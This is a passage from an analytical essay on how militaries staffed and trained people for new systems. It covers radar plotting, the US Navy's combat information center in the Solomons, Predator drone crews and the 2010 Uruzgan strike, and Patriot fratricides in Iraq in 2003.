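Training still made a visible difference. On 15 August 1940 the Luftwaffe attacked northern England, where radar operators had seen much less action than those in the south. The northern operators estimated the force at about 30 aircraft, but the pilots who met it found well over 100, according to DeGering's *Radar Contact*. The group controller recovered by sending squadrons from every airfield he had, and the Germans suffered heavy losses.

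A better comparison comes from the first radar sets built to guide night fighters. Civilian scientists at the research station tried to control interceptions and never achieved a kill. RAF controllers replaced them and, as one engineer recalled, did the job much better. The scientists understood the radar at least as well as anyone in the country, so they lacked the controller's skill. The comparison is informal, though, and the sets may also have improved in the meantime.

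A single filter room also had limits. At the end of 1940, the command began dividing the room's work among the fighter groups, according to the official despatch, printed in The Gazette, by Douglas, who had succeeded Dowding that November. Rearranging the telephone lines took until September 1941.

### Two flagships without the best radar

At sea, the plotting room had to move with the fleet, and the admiral had to choose which ship to command from. In the autumn of 1942, the US Navy was fighting to hold Guadalcanal in the Solomon Islands. Japanese ships came at night to land troops or shell the airfield, and American cruisers and destroyers tried to stop them in narrow waters close to land.

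Many of those ships carried the SC radar. Its operator saw a line on a screen with a spike wherever there was an echo. The spike gave the distance, and the position of the aerial gave the direction. To work out how several ships were arranged, somebody had to take the readings one at a time and plot them. Large echoes from nearby islands could also hide a ship.

The newer SG set had a much narrower beam than the SC because it used a wavelength of about 10 centimetres rather than about 1.5 metres. It also had a plan position indicator, the round display most people now associate with radar. DeGering explains that a line of light sweeps round the screen in step with the aerial, and each echo leaves a spot that glows until the next sweep. The officer sees coasts and other vessels as on a map, with the ship at the centre.

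At the Battle of Cape Esperance, on the night of 11 October 1942, Rear Admiral Norman Scott commanded nine ships from the heavy cruiser *San Francisco*, which had SC radar but no SG. Scott had ordered the SC sets switched off because he believed the Japanese could detect them. The light cruisers *Boise* and *Helena* had SG radar. *Helena*'s operators found the Japanese at about 14 nautical miles, but her captain did not report the contact for about 15 minutes. During that time Scott, unaware of the contact, ordered his column to reverse course, and three destroyers lost their places in the turn.

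When the reports did reach him, Scott could not tell whether they referred to the enemy or to his own missing destroyers. *Helena* used a code phrase that included the word "Roger" to ask for permission to fire. Scott answered "Roger", meaning only that he had heard, and *Helena* opened fire. About a minute later he ordered all ships to stop firing, fearing that they were hitting his destroyers. American as well as Japanese shells did hit two of them, the *Duncan*, which sank, and the *Farenholt*. The Americans nevertheless surprised the Japanese and sank a cruiser and a destroyer, and this victory gave the Navy little reason to ask why Scott had seen so little of the battle.

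In the early hours of 13 November, Rear Admiral Daniel Callaghan led thirteen ships in a single column against a Japanese force that included two battleships. He too commanded from *San Francisco*, which had no SG set. Neither did *Atlanta*, which carried Scott, now his second in command. *Helena*'s operators again made the first contact at more than 13 nautical miles. Callaghan had to ask *Helena* and the destroyer *O'Bannon* for distances and bearings over the same voice radio channel he used to steer the column. He held his fire for about 25 minutes. By then the leading destroyers had almost run into the Japanese ships, and the two forces fought at ranges where radar hardly mattered.

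Callaghan and Scott both died. Shells from *San Francisco* hit *Atlanta* and may have killed Scott. The Americans lost two light cruisers and four destroyers but prevented the bombardment of the airfield. American aircraft finished off the damaged battleship *Hiei* later the same day.

Moving to *Helena* would have given either admiral the radar picture without any new equipment. The American force would still have faced other problems, because Callaghan issued no battle plan, many of his ships had never worked together, and the Japanese had trained hard for night fighting.

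The next two battles suggest that an admiral with radar aboard still had to be ready to act on what it showed. On the night of 14 November, Rear Admiral Willis Lee, who understood radar unusually well, commanded from the battleship *Washington*, which had an SG set. The ship's guns wrecked the battleship *Kirishima* from about four nautical miles away. On 30 November, at Tassafaronga, Rear Admiral Carleton Wright also had an SG set in his flagship. His staff detected eight Japanese destroyers in good time, but he hesitated for several minutes before letting his own destroyers launch torpedoes. Japanese torpedoes then sank one of his cruisers and crippled three more.

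### The combat information center

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had already ordered a remedy. On 26 November 1942 he told his ships to set up a combat operations center, soon renamed the **combat information center** (CIC). It would collect reports from radar, lookouts, sonar and radio in one place, make sense of them and pass on the result. Nimitz left each ship to work out the details.

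Some crews had begun on their own. During the battle of 13 November, J. C. Wylie, executive officer of the destroyer *Fletcher*, stood by the SG radar display in a room behind the bridge and described what he saw by telephone to the captain and to the gun and torpedo crews. *Fletcher* came through that battle and Tassafaronga undamaged. The Navy then brought Wylie to Pearl Harbor to help write a handbook for destroyers, which the fleet issued in June 1943.

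The usual arrangement in a destroyer was as follows:

| Person | Place | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | Bridge | Commands the ship and decides when to fire |
| Evaluator, normally the executive officer | CIC, at the plotting table | Judges what the contacts are and advises the captain |
| Radar operators | Radar displays | Report distance and direction |
| Plotters | Plotting table and air plot | Mark contacts and work out their course and speed |
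| Gun and torpedo liaison officers | CIC, on telephones | Pass target data to the weapons |

The plotting table for surface ships was the **dead reckoning tracer**. The ship's compass and speed log moved a spot of light across it to show the ship's position. Plotters marked each contact by its distance and direction from the spot. After a few marks they could see where the contact was going, much as the plotters at Bentley Priory could. The room also had voice radio to the other ships.

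The most important addition was the evaluator, a senior officer who worked full time on putting together the tactical picture. In the Solomons, captains and admirals had received raw bearings and had to do this in their heads while manoeuvring and fighting. The Navy trained operators and officers ashore, including at a fleet radar centre on Oahu, and whole teams practised together. The executive officer also had to give up his former battle station. In many destroyers it was at the far end of the ship, where he could take over if a shell hit the bridge. He now worked in a room close to the captain, so one hit might kill both.

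### Whether results improved

The table gives suggestive evidence from ten major night actions in the Solomons. It counts ships that fought in each action and were lost during it or within about a day.

| Action | US ships lost | Japanese ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Esperance, October 1942 | 1 | 2 |
| Guadalcanal, 13 November 1942 | 6 | 3 |
| Guadalcanal, 14–15 November 1942 | 3 | 2 |
| Tassafaronga, November 1942 | 1 | 1 |
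| Kula Gulf, July 1943 | 1 | 2 |
| Kolombangara, July 1943 | 1 | 1 |
| Vella Gulf, August 1943 | 0 | 3 |
| Vella Lavella, October 1943 | 1 | 1 |
| Empress Augusta Bay, November 1943 | 0 | 2 |
| Cape St George, November 1943 | 0 | 3 |

In the four actions of 1942, the Americans lost 11 ships and the Japanese lost 8. In the six actions of 1943, the Americans lost 3 and the Japanese lost 12. At Vella Gulf, Commander Frederick Moosbrugger's six destroyers found four Japanese destroyers by radar, fired torpedoes before using their guns, and sank three without being hit.

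The CIC was only one reason for the Navy's improvement. By August 1943 the Navy had also corrected some of the faults in its torpedoes and stopped making its destroyers stay with a column of cruisers, and Japan was running short of ships and experienced crews. The improvement was also uneven. At Kolombangara, seven months after Nimitz's order, Rear Admiral Walden Ainsworth's staff detected a group of ships and could not tell whether they were Japanese or his own destroyers returning from a chase. He waited, and Japanese torpedoes hit two of his cruisers and sank a destroyer. As at Barking Creek, a trained staff with a good plot still lacked the data to identify what was on it. But the CIC did deal directly with two earlier problems in handling information, *Helena*'s late report and Callaghan's crowded radio channel.

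### Time and cost

Britain had almost four years between the first flight at Biggin Hill and the start of the Battle of Britain in July 1940. The work mainly required flying hours, salaries and telephone lines, though one pilot was killed at Barking Creek. The US Navy moved much faster. Nimitz issued his order about six weeks after Cape Esperance. The destroyer handbook followed seven months after the order, and the Battle of Vella Gulf was fought in the ninth month. But eleven ships were lost in the four night battles of October and November 1942. The battle of 13 November alone killed more than 1,400 American sailors, and nobody knows how many of them a working CIC would have saved.

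Britain had an easier job than the US Navy in some respects. It knew roughly where an attack would come from, its control rooms stayed in one place, and it was at peace for most of the time. The SG set reached the American fleet only in 1942, in the middle of a war, a few ships at a time. But the RAF had trained its first controllers without any radar. The Navy could have done something similar before the sets arrived, by telephoning reports of invented contacts from one compartment of a cruiser to another and timing how long they took to reach the admiral.

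## Predator drone crews and video analysts, 1995–2017

The US Navy reorganised its ships around radar in about a year of wartime, but the Predator drone took far longer to get a permanent staff. US forces first flew it on operations in 1995, and the Air Force did not create a separate career for drone pilots until 2010. By then drones were sending back video around the clock, and analysts had to interpret it. In February 2010 US helicopters killed up to 23 Afghan civilians after a Predator crew and a team of video analysts had watched them for more than three hours.

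### From a demonstration to Bosnia

The Predator began as an **advanced concept technology demonstration**, a trial in which military operators test a fairly mature prototype in realistic conditions before the Pentagon decides whether to buy more. Such trials take two to six years on average, according to *Defense Acquisitions*, and follow guidelines instead of formal regulations. They save time partly by skipping steps. Before full production, a normal programme must estimate how many operators and mechanics a system will need and plan for their training and for spare parts, while the demonstration only had to show that the Predator was useful.

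General Atomics won the contract to build the Predator in January 1994, and the aircraft flew that summer. In July 1995 a detachment took Predators to Albania to fly over Bosnia, and lost two in August. The Air Force was setting up its first Predator squadron in Nevada at about the same time, but Defense Secretary William Perry did not formally choose the Air Force to operate the aircraft until April 1996. For the first nine months of operations, no service had clear responsibility for building a permanent force of crews.

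*The Predator ACTD* (Thirtle, Johnson and Birkler, 1997) uses the Predator's move from trial to regular programme as a case study in planning such transitions. *Predator Acquisition Program Transition From Rapid To Standard Processes* (Robotham, 2012) also examines the move. The Pentagon's test office gave the harshest early assessment in October 2001, when it judged the Predator neither operationally effective nor suitable. It criticised the aircraft's reliability, its performance in bad weather and the design of the operators' controls. Better-trained crews could not have corrected most of those faults. Predators were flying over Afghanistan that same month, some of them armed with missiles.

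### The crews for one patrol

For drones, the Air Force uses **combat air patrol** to mean keeping one aircraft over an area 24 hours a day, with several taking turns. Most of the crews stay in the United States. A small team near the runway launches the drone, then hands control by satellite to two people at a base such as Creech in Nevada: a pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the cameras. The small attack drones that one soldier can now carry and fly need far less organisation.

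*Air Force* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts one drone patrol in fiscal year 2001, 15 in 2007, 44 in 2010 and 65 in 2013. A 2006 defence review expected the Predator to reach 21 patrols by 2010, but field commanders were already asking for more than that in 2007.

A 2008 Air Force study concluded that one patrol needed ten crews, each with a pilot and a sensor operator. That is ten people for each position, twice the five who can fill an ordinary post around the clock, presumably because crews also have to plan, brief and train. The study left out launching and landing the aircraft, flight-safety evaluations and some administrative work. Air Force headquarters staff told GAO that ten crews were probably too few.

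Most squadrons had fewer than ten pilots per patrol, usually between 7 and 8.5 and at times only six. Ten pilots working 40 hours a week supply 400 hours of work. Seven pilots would each have to work 57 hours a week to supply the same amount, and six would each have to work 67. Squadrons that could not supply those hours cut back on work that did not have to be done that day, which was often training. One unit commander told GAO that the battlefield commanders he supported had pointed out that his pilots needed training.

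The Air Force met the demand for drone crews by extending the tours of pilots borrowed from crewed aircraft, calling up reservists and, from 2009, sending some new graduates of pilot training straight to drones. It also moved instructors from training units to missions, which added crews immediately but reduced the number it could train for later. When the Air Force refused requests because it had too few crews, the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, sometimes overruled it.

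By December 2013 the Air Force had 1,366 drone pilots, about 85 per cent of the 1,600 it said it needed. The 65 patrols, at ten pilots each, accounted for 650 of those 1,600. The rest were for posts such as instructors, commanders and headquarters staff.

GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) found that, on average, 35 per cent of pilots in seven Air Force units had completed the training for all their required missions. An Army review found that most pilots in certain Army units had not completed fundamental training tasks in fiscal 2014. The Air Force's drone school had 63 per cent of its planned staff in March 2015, and an official told GAO that this understaffing was a key reason for the shortage of pilots across the service.

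### How the Air Force responded

Officers in the career field created in 2010 trained for about ten months and learned to fly only drones. In 2011 the Air Force permanently reclassified 477 pilots of crewed aircraft to give the new field some experienced leaders. Recruiting was harder, and in fiscal 2013 the Air Force found only 110 of the 179 new drone pilots it wanted. Officers told GAO that some colleagues looked down on flying from the ground, and secrecy made it difficult to show recruits what the work involved.

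In 2015 the Air Force raised monthly incentive pay for newer drone pilots from $650 to $1,500 and offered retention bonuses. The Pentagon also agreed to reduce patrols from 65 to 60. At the end of that year the Air Force opened the unarmed Global Hawk to enlisted pilots, and the first of them finished training in 2017. The Army and Marine Corps had long used enlisted operators, so the Air Force had limited its own supply of pilots by choosing to require officers.

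These measures helped only slowly. When GAO published *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2016) in March, the Air Force had still not updated its estimate of how many pilots it needed. Pilots on temporary loan from crewed aircraft held 37 per cent of drone pilot posts that month, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*. The requirement for drone pilots was also growing, and GAO later found that it had risen by 76 per cent since fiscal 2013.

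### The people who interpret the video

Air Force video analysts, known as screeners, watch the drone's video and report what they see. They work in the Distributed Common Ground System. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS)* (2010) describes this as a network that combines surveillance data and sends it to air and ground forces. In late 2010 General James Cartwright, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said each Predator required 19 analysts. The team that watched Uruzgan included a primary screener, who sent the reports, a geospatial analyst, who followed the vehicles on a digital map, and at least two people watching the video. Filling four posts with about five people each would take about 20 people, which may explain Cartwright's figure.

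Based on Cartwright's figure, one patrol needed about 39 pilots, sensor operators and analysts, not counting mechanics. Some of the analysts were civilian contractors. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that after Uruzgan, Army Special Operations Command asked whether a contractor might avoid making a definite call for fear of blame.

On the night of the strike, the screeners were at Hurlburt Field in Florida, the Predator crew was at Creech in Nevada and the soldiers were in Afghanistan. The screeners typed messages into a chat room. The crew's mission intelligence coordinator read them aloud, the pilot decided what to radio to an air controller beside the ground commander, and the controller told the commander. The coordinator, the pilot or the controller could soften a message or leave it out. The screeners could not speak to the controller and did not hear what the pilot told him.

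### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and its Afghan partners were in Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to search for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The crew of an American gunship saw vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. At 5:34 the gunship left because it was low on fuel, and the Predator crew took over watching the vehicles.

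The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. According to Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. The geographer Derek Gregory uses the military investigation's files to reconstruct what people said in *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations). The table compares the screeners' messages with what the pilot told the ground controller.

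| Time | Screeners' message | What the controller heard |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two, beside a vehicle | "Two possible children" and a possible rifle |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the vehicle | Possible use of human shields, after the crew thought they saw a scuffle |
| After 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be outflanking the soldiers | Nothing of this assessment |
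| After 7:30 | 21 men, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The warning about children weakened in stages. The pilot passed it on twice, and the first time he added the word "possible". The second time, his sensor operator decided, without asking the screeners, that the children were about twelve. The screeners then agreed to "adolescent", and the controller replied that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the investigation concluded that the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the commander's own controller knew about the children and discounted them.

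The screeners made mistakes too. They reported no women, though there were women in the vehicles, and they backed the crew's sightings of rifles, though nobody found a weapon afterwards. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, said he had found nothing the screeners did or failed to do that "negatively influenced the engagement". His finding is hard to accept, because a false report of a rifle would very likely have influenced the engagement.

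The pilot never passed on an assessment that may have mattered more. At about 6:55, after two fighter jets flew over, the vehicles turned west. The primary screener wrote that they appeared to be leaving and were too far from the soldiers to be going round them. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The ground commander still believed that a Taliban convoy was circling to surround him. At 8:46 two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The investigators measured their distance from Khod by then as about 15 kilometres, nearly three times as far as when the gunship first saw them. Holder puts it at 21 kilometres. The Predator crew reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. Village elders counted 23 dead, while the investigators identified 15 or 16.

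### The night shift at Kandahar

Geographical Imaginations' *Angry Eyes (2)* lists three Special Forces command posts above the team in Afghanistan, at the team's own base, Kandahar and Bagram. The Kandahar post was the best placed to help. Its staff had the Predator video on a large screen and a chat link to the screeners, so they could have compared the analysts' view with the commander's.

The officer in charge of the room overnight was a captain who had held the post for three weeks and had received little training for it. A major normally did the job, but he was away planning another operation. All three of the more senior officers were asleep, although the hours between two and six in the morning were the most dangerous. The captain said he had "just monitored". He did not wake anyone, and his log had no entries for two hours after 5:36.

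A more experienced captain took over at 7:35. He needed about 20 minutes to catch up, saw that the vehicles were moving away, and fetched the unit's lawyer. The lawyer asked for the distance to Khod, which was 12.8 kilometres, and advised that there were not enough grounds for an airstrike. At about 8:20, staff at Kandahar woke their commander, who accepted an offer of Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

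This is the best evidence that staffing affected the outcome. Within about an hour of the shift change, people in the same room, watching the same video, found a safer course. If the new captain and lawyer had been on duty at 7:10, when the screeners raised their doubts, they would have had more than an hour and a half to act. The comparison is imperfect because the vehicles seemed more harmless the farther they travelled. Even so, the new captain still thought the people in them were probably hostile.

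The plan never reached the ground commander. He usually kept his satellite equipment switched off to save its batteries. To reach him, Kandahar had to send a chat message to the Predator crew in Nevada, whose pilot would then radio the controller to have the commander turn on a telephone. The commander had the authority to order the strike himself. He testified that between 8:20 and 8:30 he had reported that he intended to do so, but the surviving record of his reports ends well before then. The day captain said he would have stopped the strike if he had heard of it.

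### Training, staffing and judgment

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) blames both inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew and "poorly functioning" command posts. These failures call for different remedies.

Training would have helped the night captain, and it would also have helped everyone use the same vocabulary. "Adolescent" meant different things to the analysts in Florida and the troops in Khod. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution but used an unofficial label that resembled the code for troops under fire, so the request reached the helicopter crews as an emergency. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, afterwards ordered standard terminology and sent trainers to the command posts.

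On this evidence, the crew shortage GAO described does not explain the strike. The Predator had a full crew, and the supervisor at Hurlburt had doubled every position on the screening team once several vehicles were moving. The extra analysts could watch more closely but still had no direct way to reach the commander.

The Predator crew's conduct was mainly a failure of judgment. Drone Wars UK (2012) quotes McHale's finding that the crew had a "propensity/bias" for attacking and played down evidence that the vehicles were harmless. A separate Air Force inquiry defended the pilot, arguing that he had only reported positions and left the commander to interpret them. But the pilot had volunteered the idea of human shields, and the commander could not weigh an assessment he never received. Inexperience does not explain every such error. The colonel at Bagram, on his fourth tour in Afghanistan,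 telephoned Kandahar to urge a strike because he thought the vehicles were still approaching Khod. He had not looked at a map and had missed a symbol on the video that showed their direction.

Holder argues instead that everyone was working to meet the conditions for a lawful strike, which meant finding weapons, adult men and a threatening manoeuvre, so nobody seriously asked whether these were civilians. If he is right, a larger and better-trained staff might just have assembled the case for a strike faster. The example of the lawyer at Kandahar counts against this view, since he worked from the same rules and advised against attacking. However, he later told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.

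McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. Adding analysts would not have solved the reporting problem. According to Stars and Stripes, the special operations headquarters had at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene.

### The case for sending the Predator early

Supporters of the demonstration can reply that waiting would have done more harm than improvising. The Predator was flying over Bosnia eighteen months after the contract. A conventional programme started at the same time might have taken ten years, which is not unusual for a military aircraft, and delivered nothing until 2004. Commanders would then have had no Predator in Bosnia, in Kosovo in 1999 or in the first years in Afghanistan. Its users also learned things on operations that planners could hardly have written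 into a training manual in 1994, because nobody expected the aircraft to carry missiles at that time.

The argument is strong for the early years. A small group of borrowed pilots was enough for one patrol, and any staffing plan drawn up in 1994 would have been far too small for the 65 patrols flown later. But the argument does not excuse later problems, including those on the night shift at Kandahar in 2010, which did not result from the haste of 1995. By 2007 the Air Force had been flying the aircraft for more than a decade and knew roughly how many people each patrol used. It still added patrols faster than it trained crews, and it waited three more years to create a career field for them.

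## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

A crew operating Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, might have one minute to correct a mistake, whereas the people watching the vehicles in Uruzgan had more than three hours. During the invasion of Iraq, between 23 March and 2 April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard the two aircraft, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The crews were qualified on their equipment, but the Army had taught them to trust it and had given them little practice in recognising its errors. The battery that shot down the Tornado had also deployed without the equipment that should have connected it to its headquarters.

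### What a Patriot crew does

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station in a vehicle. In 2003, two people in the control station controlled the firing. The battery reports to a battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, where an officer called the tactical director compares reports from several batteries. Air Force controllers manage the airspace and normally decide when a battery may fire.

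The work resembles that of the information centres of 1941, except that a computer does most of the plotting and identification:

1. The radar detects an object and follows it. Its recorded path is a **track**.
2. The computer classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, from its flight path and other characteristics.
3. The battery sends a coded radio query, known as **identification friend or foe** (IFF). A working transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.
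4. The crew can check the track's history, the safe routes for friendly aircraft and any data from the battalion.
5. The crew or the computer launches a missile. The crew can still order it to destroy itself in flight.

Standing orders limit when a crew may fire. UPI (2003) describes three levels of restriction. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at something it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only on a specific order or in self-defence. Patriot crews reportedly worked under weapons hold in the 1991 Gulf War, and they fired on no allied aircraft.

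The system also has two operating modes, which John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's work | Tracks, classifies and supports the decision | Does all this and launches the missile |
| Crew's work | Authorises each launch | Watches, and stops a launch if it is wrong |
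| Result if the crew does nothing | No launch | Launch |

### How automatic mode became normal

The engineers who designed Patriot's automatic mode adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer could engage targets with almost no human involvement because nothing friendly was likely to be flying that high. Patriot works much lower, among airliners, fighters and drones. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode.

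In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for a person to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Pentagon at first claimed to have shot down 41 of the 42 Scuds it had targeted, but Congress's auditors later put the success rate nearer 9 per cent. According to Hawley, the Army still came home full of confidence in automatic mode, and then used less experienced crews and trained them less. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble.

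There were other warnings. In Green Flag, a 1988 exercise described by UPI, organisers jammed radio and IFF signals. When fighters strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly aircraft half the time. With IFF working again, the rate fell to 6 per cent. A 1993 test also produced many simulated fratricides (mistaken attacks on one's own side) when aircraft and missile batteries shared the same airspace.

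A simulation reported in 1995 suggested that crews could reduce fratricide by waiting before they fired at aircraft. Friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected paths did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off them for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds cut the risk of fratricide by 86 per cent and let no additional hostile aircraft through. Crews could not use this delay against a missile due to arrive in one minute, because it would hit before they fired.

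### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March GMT), two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

The best public account of the Tornado shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals, was flying straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

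The Board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, in a passage about ballistic missiles. The Board's figure is probably better, since its members had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. During that minute they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The Board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working. Bergquist's staff on Oahu had lacked the same kind of information when no Navy officer sat at the plotting table.

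The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion. The word has misled some later readers because it also describes machines that act without people. The Board recorded that the crew launched the missile, and that an IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. These findings do not support the argument in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that automation was probably sufficient on its own to cause the shootdown.

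The Board found that the crew were "fully trained". But they had learned to recognise threats in general rather than those Iraq had, and had spent little time on false alarms. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too general. Its programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, which made them broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The Army also taught crews to react quickly and engage early. If this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

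The Tornado's transponder had a fault. Ground crew had checked it before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The Board suspected a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

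US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That explanation leaves out most of what the British found. The Board listed eight contributory factors, including a return route planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the case, argues that accidents in complex systems can arise from the way parts interact, even when no single part has failed. In this case the transponder had failed, but transponders do fail, and a safe procedure would have allowed for it.

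### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt no soldiers, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. UPI, repeating a Washington Post report, says the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode, which would mean nobody was at the controls to notice the mistake.

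It is uncertain whether the Patriot would have fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* presents the pilot as having averted disaster by shooting first, but many other aircrews escaped without attacking the battery. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, wrote that some crews tracked by Patriot radars had dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and radioed the airborne controllers to get the battery to break its lock. A review by the Pentagon's scientific advisers said that the F-16 pilot had believed he was facing an enemy missile site, so he too was acting on incomplete identification.

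### The F/A-18, 2 April

After losing the Tornado, the RAF received assurances that the Americans had changed their rules. A British group captain said he could "categorically assure" his crews that there was no danger of an accidental engagement. Patriot units were also putting their launchers on standby, so they could leave the system in automatic mode but no missile would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch.

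Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* with his squadron commander after a mission near Karbala. Hawley's account and Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), give this sequence:

1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command post labelled the track accordingly.
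2. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, reported a missile too and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.
3. Operators in all three places grew more confident because their reports agreed.
4. The tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.

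White, who was wearing night-vision goggles, radioed that he had seen two missiles launched. Six seconds later he was dead.

Accounts of the fourth step disagree. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says the tactical director only wanted to prepare for a launch, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which Brookings quotes, the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley's version is the most specific, and his team had read documents from the official inquiries. If he is right, the precaution adopted after the Tornado was shot down made the second accident possible. The standby procedure was at most ten days old, so the battalion had little time to rehearse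 it.

The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting radar. If the same interference reached both batteries, the second report did not confirm the first. On his account there was no Iraqi missile. The interceptor flew to the position the computer had predicted for one, switched on its seeker and detected White's aircraft.

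This would also answer a question that White's father raised with UPI. He pointed out that even if his son's transponder had failed, the squadron commander flying beside him also had one. If the operators were tracking a missile that did not exist, a working transponder on either aircraft might have made no difference.

The official verdicts on the soldiers are confusing. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that they had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not say how. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley considered the proposed reprimand unfair, and it seems harsh if the director had only seconds to realise that an order to prepare had become an order to fire.

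The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can arrive before a unit gets approval. Patriot had no more missiles to stop, which was lucky for the troops it was protecting.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), the scientific advisory group that reviewed the F-16 incident, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable, and none of the nine did any damage. Iraq fired more than nine missiles, however, and Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), found 23 launches in an Army report.

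In the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. Even with all 23 launches it would be nearly 1,800 to 1. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, a warning can easily be false even when the system rarely makes mistakes:

share of warnings that are real = real missiles ÷ (real missiles + false warnings)

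If the system detected every missile and mistook one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would give 9 real warnings and 41 false ones, so fewer than one warning in five would be real. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, 96 per cent of the warnings would have been real. The error rate is invented, and many sorties never came near a Patriot, but the example shows why a crew's trust in a warning should depend on the ratio of enemy missiles to friendly aircraft. Patriot crews had learned habits suited to a heavy missile attack, but in this war almost everything overhead was friendly.

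The advisers identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and they were puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air defence systems did not share their data well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating methods, displays and software were too automatic for the conditions. Better crew training would mainly help with the third shortfall.

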